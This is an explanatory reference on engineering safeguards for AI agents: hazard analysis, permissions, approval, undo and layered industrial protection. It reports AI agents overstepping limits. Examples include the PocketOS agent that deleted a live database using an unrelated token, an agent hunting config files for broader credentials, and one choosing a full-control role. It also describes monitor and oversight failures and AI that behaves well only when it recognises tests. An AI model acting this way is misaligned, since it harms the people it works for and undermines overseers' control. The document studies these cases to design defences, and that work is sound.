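Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) also works back from unacceptable outcomes, but it assumes an attacker. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed the four-phase method to protect critical infrastructure. CCE starts from the premise that a network targeted by a skilled attacker "can and will be penetrated". *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells teams to assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and has plenty of resources.

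**Consequence prioritisation.** The team lists events that would stop the organisation from doing its essential work, removes those that nobody could cause through computers, and scores the rest. In the laboratory's example for electricity companies, each event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria. The area affected, the duration and the breadth of the attack have a weight of 3, safety and confidence in the restored system a weight of 2, and cost a weight of 1, so the maximum score is 5 × 14 = 70.

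In the laboratory's worked example, a power failure that wrecked a steam turbine scores 38 points, or 54%. With the same weights, an event that kills someone but rates "low" on everything else scores only 22 points, or 31%. Freeman and colleagues say each organisation should set its own weights, and a water works would have good reason to raise the safety weight.

**System-of-systems analysis.** The team maps the equipment, software, suppliers and people involved in the worst events. It looks for "unverified trust", such as a contractor's laptop that nobody checks but that can reprogram the dosing controller. The map would be very useful to an attacker, so the team must protect it.

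**Consequence-based targeting.** The team plans the attack in detail, including what information and access the attacker would need and where they could most easily get them. The team can then see where the organisation could block or detect the attack.

**Mitigations and protections.** A protection makes the event impossible to cause through computers, while a mitigation only helps people detect, contain or recover from an attack. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a protection for a tank: a separate float switch that physically disconnects the pump when the tank is full. Such a switch would have prevented the overflow described at the start of this reference, regardless of the stuck sensor's reading.

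CCE exposes a weakness in the five constraints above. The first two are software in the dosing controller, and an attacker who can reprogram the controller can delete them. Suppose the pump can deliver 10 litres an hour of a solution with 100 grams of chlorine per litre. At full speed it would add 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour, or 20 mg/L by day and 100 mg/L at night. A pump limited to 1 litre an hour would reduce the worst case to 2 mg/L by day and 10 mg/L at night. The smaller pump solves the daytime problem without any software. At night the works still depends on the second analyser and its valve, which must have no network connection.

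CCE also applies well to AI errors, although it was not designed for them. An attacker with every password can send any command the agent can, so a protection that stops this attacker from causing an overdose also stops the agent from causing one.

The two methods catch different problems because they start from different points. STPA starts with losses and examines every command, including routine ones that nobody is attacking, so it catches the agent's twelve increases. A CCE team might never look at that problem, because it needs no attacker and the overdose is mild. The team could also drop a chlorine level that is slightly too low for a month, since undramatic events score low. CCE starts with a few disasters and traces each one to the equipment, so it is better at exposing safeguards that depend on the same computer. A small works could reasonably use CCE for the severe overdose and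 STPA for everything else.

### Rules for data and tool calls

An agent that works through software tools has no hardware to replace, so its constraints have to be written as rules that a program can check. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to derive such rules from STPA. In its example, an agent resolves calendar clashes for a user who has booked treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

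Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information counts as a loss. So does a late notification, because the other attendees value timely notice. From these losses they derive two requirements, which they then make precise enough for software to enforce. The first, a rule on data flow, forbids any email containing details that must be kept private from the recipient. The second, a rule on the order of tool calls, requires the agent to email every attendee directly after it changes an event.

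A program outside the agent would check each tool call before it runs. It would block forbidden data flows, require certain follow-up calls, let safe calls through, and ask the user about uncertain ones. The program needs labels for this, so Doshi and colleagues want every tool to carry labels stating what it can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output can be trusted. At the water works, one rule could stop text from an unverified email from influencing the dose, and another could require a message to the operator after every change.

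Required calls can catch some failures to act, but the rule in the calendar example applies only after the agent has changed an event. If the agent never notices the clash, nothing triggers the rule.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, a mathematical description that software can search for violations. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none up to a set length when they were applied. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the rules. This shows that the rules are consistent and work as intended if the labels are right, but not that developers can label real tools correctly. The program to intercept real tool calls was still only planned. Checking tool calls against fixed rules is not new in itself, and *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes several systems that do it.

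### When people lose control of the agent

In the dosing example, the agent is the controller and the water is what it controls. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, look one level higher, where a person is the controller and the AI is part of what the person controls. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) They sort the causes of lost control by where in this loop they arise:

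- **The person's decisions.** The person may be too slow, may have relaxed the rules after a quiet period, or may depend on the AI too much to switch it off.
- **The person's picture of the AI.** The person may overestimate its abilities, or may trust tests in which it behaved well only because it recognised them as tests.
- **The AI itself.** It may pursue goals that its designers did not intend and ignore commands that conflict with them.
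- **The connections between them.** Commands or feedback may arrive late, or the AI may exploit the login system so that it can treat a genuine order as fake.

The first group is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent has run the works for two years and everyone who knew how to set the dose by hand has left. The operator notices strange doses and has a working kill switch, but doesn't use it because nobody could take over. A suitable constraint would require staff to run the works by hand one day a month.

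Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of causes but do not measure how common each one is. They tried it on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency whose AI agents search chats for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to apply. This is weak evidence because they designed the checklist themselves and did not compare it with another method. They also leave open whether it would work for AI far more capable than people.

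In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company reconstructed from public documents. They found that the documents name someone who can expand the agent's use but nobody who can restrict it. They acknowledge that someone with that authority may exist without appearing in public documents. The same gap could arise at the water works if engineers may raise the dose limit on request but nobody is responsible for lowering it again.

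Another hazard in their analysis is a mismatch between the safeguards and the abilities of the model in use. An STPA table can therefore go out of date even if the plant doesn't change. If the water company installs a more capable model in its dosing agent, someone has to go through the table again.

### Letting AI draft the analysis

STPA takes a lot of tedious work, so engineers have begun using language models to draft the tables. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out that a drafting tool can itself create danger, for example by citing a safety standard that does not exist. They applied STPA to their own tool and turned the results into rules and automatic checks.

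For every command, the tool creates four empty slots, one for each type of unsafe command, so that it does not rely on the model to list all four unprompted. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. The tool also records every request to the model and blocks the final report if it fails the checks, unless an engineer overrides the block and gives a reason.

Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The most thorough model averaged 183 unsafe commands per system and the least thorough 45. Fixed slots cannot remove this difference, because the model first decides which controllers and commands exist. If it leaves out a command, the tool creates no slots for it. This is the same gap as in the *STPA Handbook*'s claim of completeness. A longer list is not necessarily better either,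 since it may contain repetitions or trivial entries. (All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.)

In another test, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or overconfident conclusions. Rules written for STPA raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, but general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. The scoring reflects the researchers' own view of a safe answer, and no practising safety engineers have scored the same work. The results so far support using AI to draft a table only if engineers then check and correct it.

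When a model's answers broke off in eight slots, the tool recorded them in the table as "not applicable" and logged the fault. A reader who saw only the table could mistake these failed answers for judgements that there was no danger.

### The objection from incomplete lists

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. An agent with 30 tools can make 30⁵, or about 24 million, different sequences of five calls, before counting the different inputs each call can take. Supporters largely accept this. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope. Barrett and colleagues say that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list, and Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would find different hazards in the same documents.

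*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) criticises rules derived from STPA for requiring designers to list hazards in advance. It proposes checking each action against policies and the current state of the system just before it takes place. This helps when the right answer depends on current conditions, such as whether water is flowing. But someone still has to write the policies. A program cannot flag an analyser reading of 3 mg/L as too high unless a person has already set the limit.

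There are far fewer possible losses than possible causes. The 2 mg/L chlorine limit stops an overdose whether it comes from a misplaced decimal point, a planted instruction or something nobody has imagined. Analysts can set the limit without predicting why the agent would request too much chlorine, as long as they know that the excess is harmful and where to block it.

Designers can also narrow an agent's authority until the analysis becomes manageable. Without boosts, the dosing agent has only two commands, so the table has eight cells to fill in. The underlying model's other abilities add no rows as long as those two commands are the agent's only way to affect the world.

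These replies fail when the missing item is a loss. The five hazards listed for the water works omit a real one. Chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products, some of which may raise the risk of cancer over many years. When the agent correctly raises the dose after heavy rain, the water contains more of these by-products, even though every reading stays within limits. None of the five constraints would prevent this. A water chemist would probably have noticed the omission, which is a good reason to include one on the team, but a newer field may have no such expert.

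Narrowing authority fails when an agent needs broad tools to be useful. A web browser or a command line is one row in a table, but it allows almost any action a person could take at a computer. Email is similarly broad because the agent can use it to act through other people. A dosing agent with email could persuade an engineer to raise the 2 mg/L limit, and the dosing controller would then accept the higher dose.

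Separate analyses of narrow agents can also miss the agents' combined effects. Suppose a second agent moves most of the pumping to the night, when electricity is cheaper. It doesn't control the chlorine, but it changes the flows that the dosing limits depend on. Someone has to analyse the two agents as one system, and that work grows with every agent the company adds.

For some agents, the analysis should therefore lead to a decision not to use them. Doshi and colleagues accept that high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy or no agent at all. Barrett and colleagues argue that mapping a system can be worthwhile even if it only shows that nobody could control the system and nobody should build it. The water company has an easier choice because it can let a general-purpose agent read all its data but issue only the two dosing commands. If the agent also needs a browser, email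 and the engineers' passwords, the company can no longer rely on the eight-cell table.

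## Permissions, approval and undo

The dosing agent is easy to limit because it has only two commands. Agents that pay invoices or manage servers need more commands, and each one needs its own restrictions. Suppose a small company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The company can choose from eight controls, and how well each one works depends partly on where that control runs.

| Control | For the payment agent | Where it runs | What it misses |
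|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | The agent's password can create payments but cannot add suppliers | At the bank | Wrong payments to existing suppliers |
| List of allowed actions | The agent may read invoices and request payments, nothing else | In a program between the agent and its tools | Anything the agent can reach by another route |
| Caps on size and rate | At most $2,000 a payment and two payments a minute | At the bank | Many small wrong payments |
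| Preview | Staff see who would receive what before any money moves | On a copy of the ledger | Anything missing from the copy |
| Staged execution | One invoice first, the rest after the supplier confirms receipt | In the program that releases payments | Harm from the first payment |
| Delay | Each payment waits a day | At the bank | Errors that nobody notices within the day |
| Human approval | A clerk releases the payment | In an app that the agent cannot operate | Errors that the clerk overlooks |
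| Undo | The bank recalls the payment | At both banks | Money that the recipient has already withdrawn |

The first row applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs. Agents do not reliably follow this principle. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone at the AI company asked its coding agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full control of the account, but an automatic check blocked it.

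Controls enforced by the bank are the hardest to get around. A list of allowed actions in the company's software works only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. If the agent can use a command line and finds a password with broader permissions in a file, it can contact the bank directly and bypass the list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

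### Why an instruction is not a limit

The table leaves out the most common control, an instruction in the agent's prompt. An instruction such as "Never pay more than $2,000" makes a larger payment less likely, but if the model requests $20,000 anyway, the bank will pay it. A cap in the bank's software would reject the request regardless of why the model made it.

Auto mode, the automatic check in Anthropic's coding agent, falls between an instruction and a fixed cap. A second AI model reviews risky commands before they run. The agent cannot skip this review, and it cannot talk the reviewing model into approving a command, because that model does not see the agent's explanations. But the review still depends on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. When Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the check let 17% through. In most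 of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A fixed cap does not make this mistake, but it can enforce only what someone has been able to write as a rule.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing.

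The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It found the token it needed, a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, and the live database was gone nine seconds later.

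The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The agent had instructions not to guess and not to run destructive commands unless a user asked. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". The post also quotes the agent's written "confession", but this is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. One of them also linked to a later post in which Crane wrote that Cursor had been in "plan mode", which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves, though another commenter doubted this.

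Railway's version, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs on two points.

Crane writes that every Railway token has unrestricted power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS had one for its entire account. He concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab can both be partly right, because the narrower tokens restrict where a program can act more than what it can do there. Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf.

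Crane writes that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared, and quotes Railway's documentation as support. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable.

The accounts of the recovery also seem to conflict, but mostly because they measure from different starting points. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. The live data were missing for about two days.

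A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion. A token limited to the staging environment might not have, because staging and the live system may have shared the volume (neither account is clear on this). A delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the route the agent used deleted them at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

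Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. This condition is essential because an agent that has decided to delete a volume will probably answer "yes" when asked to confirm. A cap on the number of requests would not have prevented the deletion, since the agent sent only one. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* notes that the data survived because Railway had a copy that the agent could not reach.

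In another case, in July 2026, a newer Claude model mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*).

### How much an agent can lose before someone stops it

When an agent repeats a harmful action, three figures put a ceiling on the loss:

**maximum loss = largest action × actions per minute × minutes until stopped**

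The payment agent can send $2,000 at a time, twice a minute. If staff need 30 minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the company can lose 2,000 × 2 × 30 = $120,000. An alarm that cuts the 30 minutes to five reduces the possible loss to $20,000. Slowing the agent to one payment every five minutes reduces it to $12,000 even if staff still take 30 minutes.

The ceiling holds only if something outside the agent enforces the caps. The caps must cover all agents together, because ten agents that each had these limits could lose $1.2 million. The minutes must be counted from the first bad payment, not from the alarm, until all payments have stopped, including those already in the queue. The ceiling also assumes that no action causes a loss larger than its nominal size. That is roughly true of a payment to a fraudster, but a $2,000 payment that empties the account on payday can cost far more, and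 opening one circuit breaker can overload others.

In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that a coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or roughly 28,000 a minute. At that rate, a person who took five minutes to react could lose about 140,000 files. A cap of 60 files a minute would have limited the loss to about 100 files in the same 100 seconds. The cap would have to count files rather than commands, because one command can delete a whole folder.

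PocketOS is the opposite case. The agent destroyed everything in a single action, so slowing the agent down or responding faster would not have changed the result. Only a limit on how much one action could destroy would have helped.

### When small actions add up

By the same formula, small payments can add up to a large loss if nobody notices them for a long time. Suppose the agent pays a fraudster $500 every hour. Each payment is well under the $2,000 cap, and one an hour is far below the rate limit. After 30 days the company has lost 500 × 24 × 30 = $360,000.

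A cumulative limit caps the total the agent can pay out over a period. If the bank allows the agent only $20,000 a day, the company can lose at most $20,000 in half an hour instead of $120,000. But the fraudster receives only $12,000 a day, so a daily limit does not catch this fraud. A second limit of $5,000 a month for any new recipient would stop it after ten payments. A company therefore needs limits over different periods and for each recipient, and the running totals must persist when the agent restarts or another agent takes over.

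Physical settings need the same protection. Suppose an agent may move the set point of a 5-metre tank by at most 10 centimetres at a time. Twenty-five permitted moves would raise it from 3 metres to 5.5, and the tank would overflow. The limit has to apply to the level itself as well as to the size of each step.

Sometimes the steps are different actions that are harmful only in combination. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) calls these "mosaic actions" and proposes that an agent examine the combined consequences of its whole plan before acting. In the payment example, updating a supplier's bank details and paying the supplier are both routine, but together they can send the money to a thief. Limits on payment amounts don't detect this. A rule could block payments to any account whose details changed in the past week, or an approval request could show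 the clerk both steps together. The title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this problem.

### What human reviewers catch

People asked to approve every action can miss most of the dangerous ones. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment, and researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

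Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and people protecting their own database might read more carefully. But low stakes do not easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session. One would expect such a drop from approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests.

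Approval rates are weaker evidence against human approval than the planted commands are, because the rate alone cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Anthropic's coding agent, and an earlier figure was 93%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites the earlier figure as an admission that human approval does not work as a safety control. But if one request in a thousand is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests.

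Fatigue is only one of the difficulties. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users have to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's accuracy and anticipating the possible consequences of its steps. It also describes automation bias and anchoring, in which people tend to agree with a decision they see before forming their own. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that checking an AI that is usually right is hard even with help.

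Attackers can exploit fatigue too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that would tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats attention as a limited resource and assumes each request uses some of it. In Turan's model, sending more actions to a reviewer improves safety up to a point and then reduces it. Turan presents this simulation result as a reason to study real reviewers, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

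Reviewers also need time. At two payments a minute, the payment agent produces 120 requests an hour. A clerk who needs two minutes to check each one can review only 30 an hour, and so either falls behind by 90 payments an hour or stops checking properly. Waiting for approval can also cause harm when the action is urgent. If the person who must approve switching off the overflowing tank's pump is asleep, fifty minutes may not be enough time to get their approval.

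### The case for asking a person

Human approval is still useful because people can use information that never reaches the computer. A clerk may know that a supplier has just gone bankrupt, or can phone to ask whether its bank details have really changed. People also seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent presents, compared with 3% of those requests. They probably reject some plans as a matter of taste rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that people do read plans.

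Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and official guidance for operational technology also calls for human involvement. The Singapore Consensus describes the tiers of approval OpenAI set for Operator, its web-browsing agent. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

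The dispute is therefore mostly about how many actions to send to a person. Requests about harmless actions use up the attention that the dangerous ones need. Four questions, asked in order, can keep the number down:

1. **Could the action, alone or added to earlier ones, cause an unacceptable loss?** If not, the agent can go ahead within its caps. A $300 payment to a regular supplier passes here.
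2. **Can someone reliably notice and undo it before the harm occurs?** If so, a delay and a record are enough. Deleting a volume that stays recoverable for 48 hours may pass, if its owner would miss it within minutes and can tolerate the outage.
3. **Can a fixed rule tell good cases from bad ones?** If so, a program should decide. It can reject a chlorine dose above 2 mg/L without asking anyone.
4. **Does a person have the time and independent information to judge?** If so, the action needs approval. A change to a supplier's bank details belongs here, because a clerk can phone the supplier on a known number.

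If the answer to the last question is no, the agent should not have the authority to take the action. Asking for approval anyway would only make someone responsible for a decision they cannot assess.

If an agent asks for approval only before irreversible actions, few actions in software may need it. The software company Cosmic, summarising research on how people use agents, reports that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 400 actions a day would make about three approval requests instead of 400. About half of the actions in that research were software engineering, so an agent that runs machinery would probably need approval more often.

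petermccannstrain's *Tools Give Models Hands* proposes a similar test, which scores each tool from 0 to 3 on how far it reaches, how hard its effects are to undo and how late anyone would notice. The worst score decides. A 3 rules out unattended use, a 2 requires approval, and a tool with nothing above 1 can run freely. Using the worst score prevents two reassuring scores from hiding a disastrous one. An email tool that can write to every customer scores 3 for reach, but engineers can lower the score by limiting it to one recipient. It makes sense to try this kind of change before adding another approval request.

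One objection to narrow permissions is that they only move the danger elsewhere, because some system with broad powers has to issue the narrow credentials. The essay accepts this but argues that one powerful system is easier to watch than many powerful passwords scattered across files. That trade is reasonable only if somebody does watch the issuing system, since an attacker who takes it over gains all its powers.

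### Preview and undo outside the computer

A computer can copy a database exactly, run a command on the copy and list every difference. One Hacker News commenter describes a service that responds to a deletion request with a list of everything it would delete and a one-time code. The deletion goes ahead only when someone returns the code, and if the data changes in the meantime, the deletion needs a new approval. An agent that receives the code can approve its own request, so the service should send the code to a person.

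Software can also restore an earlier state exactly. In auto mode, Anthropic's agent can edit files inside a project without a safety check each time, partly because people can review the changes in the project's version history. Preview and undo are almost guaranteed to work when there is a complete copy and a tested way to restore it.

They still protect only what the copy includes. After the PocketOS recovery, another Railway customer accidentally deleted data with a command inside the database and asked for the same help. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, someone replied that the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguards applied to deleting whole volumes. Undo can also come too late. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. A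 48-hour delay, for example, does not protect a table that staff open only at the end of the month.

In the physical world, a preview is a prediction from a model of the equipment. Suppose the dosing agent simulates a dose of 1.8 mg/L. If the river water uses up 0.8 mg/L, as it did after the heavy rain, 1.0 mg/L will remain, which is within the limits of 0.3 and 2 mg/L. But nobody has measured the water that will arrive in the next hour. If it could use up anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6 mg/L, between 0.2 and 1.5 mg/L would remain, and the lowest values are unsafe. Engineers should accept the dose only if the whole range of results stays within the limits, and even then they are relying on their estimate of that range.

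Reversing a physical action means taking a new action, which needs time, carries its own risks and may not repair the damage. An agent can close a valve that it opened by mistake, but this does not recover the water that has already flowed through. Cooling an overheated reactor does not restore a spoiled batch or a weakened weld, and cooling it too fast may crack the vessel.

Staged execution is especially useful for machinery. An agent can open a steam valve by 5%, wait for the temperature to settle and compare it with the predicted temperature before opening the valve further. After each step, the agent has a measurement where it previously had only a prediction. The first step can still be too large, and a faulty thermometer can make every step look safe, so the equipment needs protection that does not depend on the agent or its sensors.

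## Industrial processes and machines: operating limits and independent protection

Engineers give a hazardous process several layers of protection, each of which should work even if the others fail. Suppose two chemicals react in a vessel and cooling water removes the heat. Above 120°C the reaction produces heat faster than the water can remove it, so the temperature keeps rising by itself and the pressure can burst the vessel. An AI optimiser sets the target temperature, and a hotter reactor makes more product per hour.

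| Layer | What it does at the reactor | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safer design | A narrow feed pipe keeps little unreacted chemical in the vessel, so a runaway reaction releases less heat | Someone fits a wider pipe |
| Ordinary control | Adjusts the cooling water to hold the target temperature, normally 90°C | The target or the sensor reading is wrong |
| Alarm | Alerts the operator at 100°C | The operator is busy with other alarms |
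| Interlock | Blocks the feed pump unless cooling water is flowing | A technician bypasses it for maintenance and forgets to restore it |
| Safety instrumented system | Uses its own sensor, logic and valves to cut the feed and start emergency cooling at 110°C | A hidden fault develops between tests |
| Physical relief | A metal disc bursts at a set pressure and vents the vessel into a catch tank | Solidified product blocks the vent |

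Engineers call an automatic shutdown by the safety instrumented system a trip, so 110°C is the trip setting.

Safer design comes first because it does not have to detect anything or react in time. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation sets a similar order for manufacturers, who must eliminate or minimise hazards through design, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about the remaining risks. Koelemij observes that AI safety has many protection layers but "very few equivalents of inherent safety". Training makes a dangerous command less likely, whereas a physical limit such as a narrow pipe reduces the damage that any command can do.

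### Keeping the optimiser away from the trip

If engineers reward an optimiser for output, every trip lowers its score, including a trip that prevents an explosion. Suppose the temperature rises by 4°C a minute when cooling fails, and emergency cooling takes a minute to work. A trip at 110°C leaves two and a half minutes before the reactor reaches 120°C, but a trip at 118°C leaves thirty seconds, which is too short for emergency cooling to work. In normal operation, the higher setting looks like an improvement because it causes fewer false trips and lets the reactor run hotter. If the plant has never had a runaway reaction, its operating data contain no example of the accident that the lower setting prevents.

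Koelemij argues that an autonomous system should never both optimise a process and protect it. It should not be able to change trip settings, modify the shutdown logic or bypass a safeguard. An AI system that misjudges a reactor's state when choosing a target is also likely to misjudge it when deciding whether to shut down, since it uses the same data for both. Even authentic data can mislead it because, as Koelemij notes, such data can be out of date or unsuitable for the decision.

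The trip setting belongs in a separate controller that the optimiser can read but not change. The optimiser can still suggest a new setting, which engineers can review like any other change to the plant.

There is a reasonable case for giving AI some part in protection. A fixed temperature limit is crude, and a model that considers pressure, flow and temperature together might recognise a runaway reaction at 95°C, before the limit is reached. The plant can let the model shut the reactor down early, as long as the model cannot delay or prevent the trip. This will cause some unnecessary shutdowns, which are acceptable for this reactor because it is safe once the feed stops, but not for a process in which a sudden stop is dangerous.

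### Calculating whether the layers are enough

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an initiating event, such as a bad command, will get past every protection layer and cause an accident. Analysts multiply the event's frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when needed.

Suppose the optimiser issues a dangerous command once every ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 100. The company's target is at most one explosion every 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ a year).

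**0.1 commands a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 explosions a year (10⁻⁴)**

The result is one explosion in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate. Even if every reactor met the target, a company with 1,000 such reactors would expect one explosion a century.

The company could close the gap by adding a third independent layer that fails 1 time in 10, or by improving the safety instrumented system. Chambers (2020) explains in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* that LOPA can be used to calculate the failure probability such a system has to achieve to meet a target. Here that probability is 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 demands.

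The calculation is only as reliable as the figures used in it. SEPA's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance for UK sites with major accident hazards, suggests a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.01 for an operator who has to react to an alarm, depending on competence and training. If the company chose 0.01 instead of 0.1, its calculation would meet the target without any change at the plant. SEPA therefore expects companies to justify the values they use.

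The frequency of bad commands is especially uncertain for an AI system, and a few months of good operation cannot show that they occur only once in ten years. If the optimiser issued a dangerous command every month, an explosion would occur about every 83 years with the same two layers. The company must also include causes unrelated to AI. If the cooling valve sticks once every ten years and the same layers guard against it, this adds another 10⁻⁴ explosions a year.

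### When layers fail together

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once for the same reason. For example, a technician may calibrate the alarm's sensor and the trip's sensor with the same faulty instrument, so that both read too low.

Suppose a shared fault of this kind disables all the electronic layers on 1 demand in 500, in addition to their separate failures. The table shows how this changes the result.

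| Protection | Explosions a year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and trip, no shared fault | 0.1 × 0.001 = 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times too many |
| Alarm, trip and a second electronic trip that fails 1 time in 10, no shared fault | 0.1 × 0.0001 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ | On target |
| Alarm and both trips, with the shared fault | 0.1 × (0.002 + 0.0001) = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 21 times too many |
| Alarm, one trip and a bursting disc that fails 1 time in 10, with the shared fault in the electronics | 0.1 × (0.002 + 0.001) × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 times too many |

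Three layers that share a fault protect the reactor less well than two that don't. The shared fault alone causes 2 × 10⁻⁴ explosions a year, so adding more electronic trips would barely help. The disc does help, because it has no sensor to calibrate.

An AI system can also be a shared cause of failure across protection layers. If one agent schedules maintenance for every layer, or one model writes the software for both trips, a single mistake could disable them all. A shared sensor is another such cause, as with the pump and its cut-off in the first tank example.

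The accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in England began with a stuck gauge. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank that could hold 6 million litres. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the UK regulators' account of the causes, the gauge stopped registering the rising level at 3:05 a.m. The tank's three alarms were set at different levels but all relied on this gauge, so none went off. Staff normally waited for an alarm before acting.

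An independent switch should have closed the valves automatically. It needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and did not fit it. By 5:37 a.m. petrol was spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

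The gauge and the switch had different technical faults, so a check for shared parts would have missed the danger. The regulators attributed both faults to poor maintenance and management. The gauge had been sticking intermittently since August, but neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors dealt with it effectively.

After the accident, a working group recommended LOPA for deciding how reliable overfill protection had to be. UKOPA (2025), a British association of pipeline operators, records that regulators then reviewed a sample of the assessments and found "fundamental errors" in how companies had calculated and assigned independent layers. Finding out what the layers have in common is harder than the arithmetic, which is simple.

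### Handing control to a simpler program

A trip usually stops production. Runtime assurance is meant to avoid trips by intervening earlier. An AI model or other complex controller runs the process in normal conditions while a separate monitor watches the process. The monitor gives control to a simple backup controller before the process reaches a state from which the backup could no longer recover it. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers, which is much easier than verifying a neural network.

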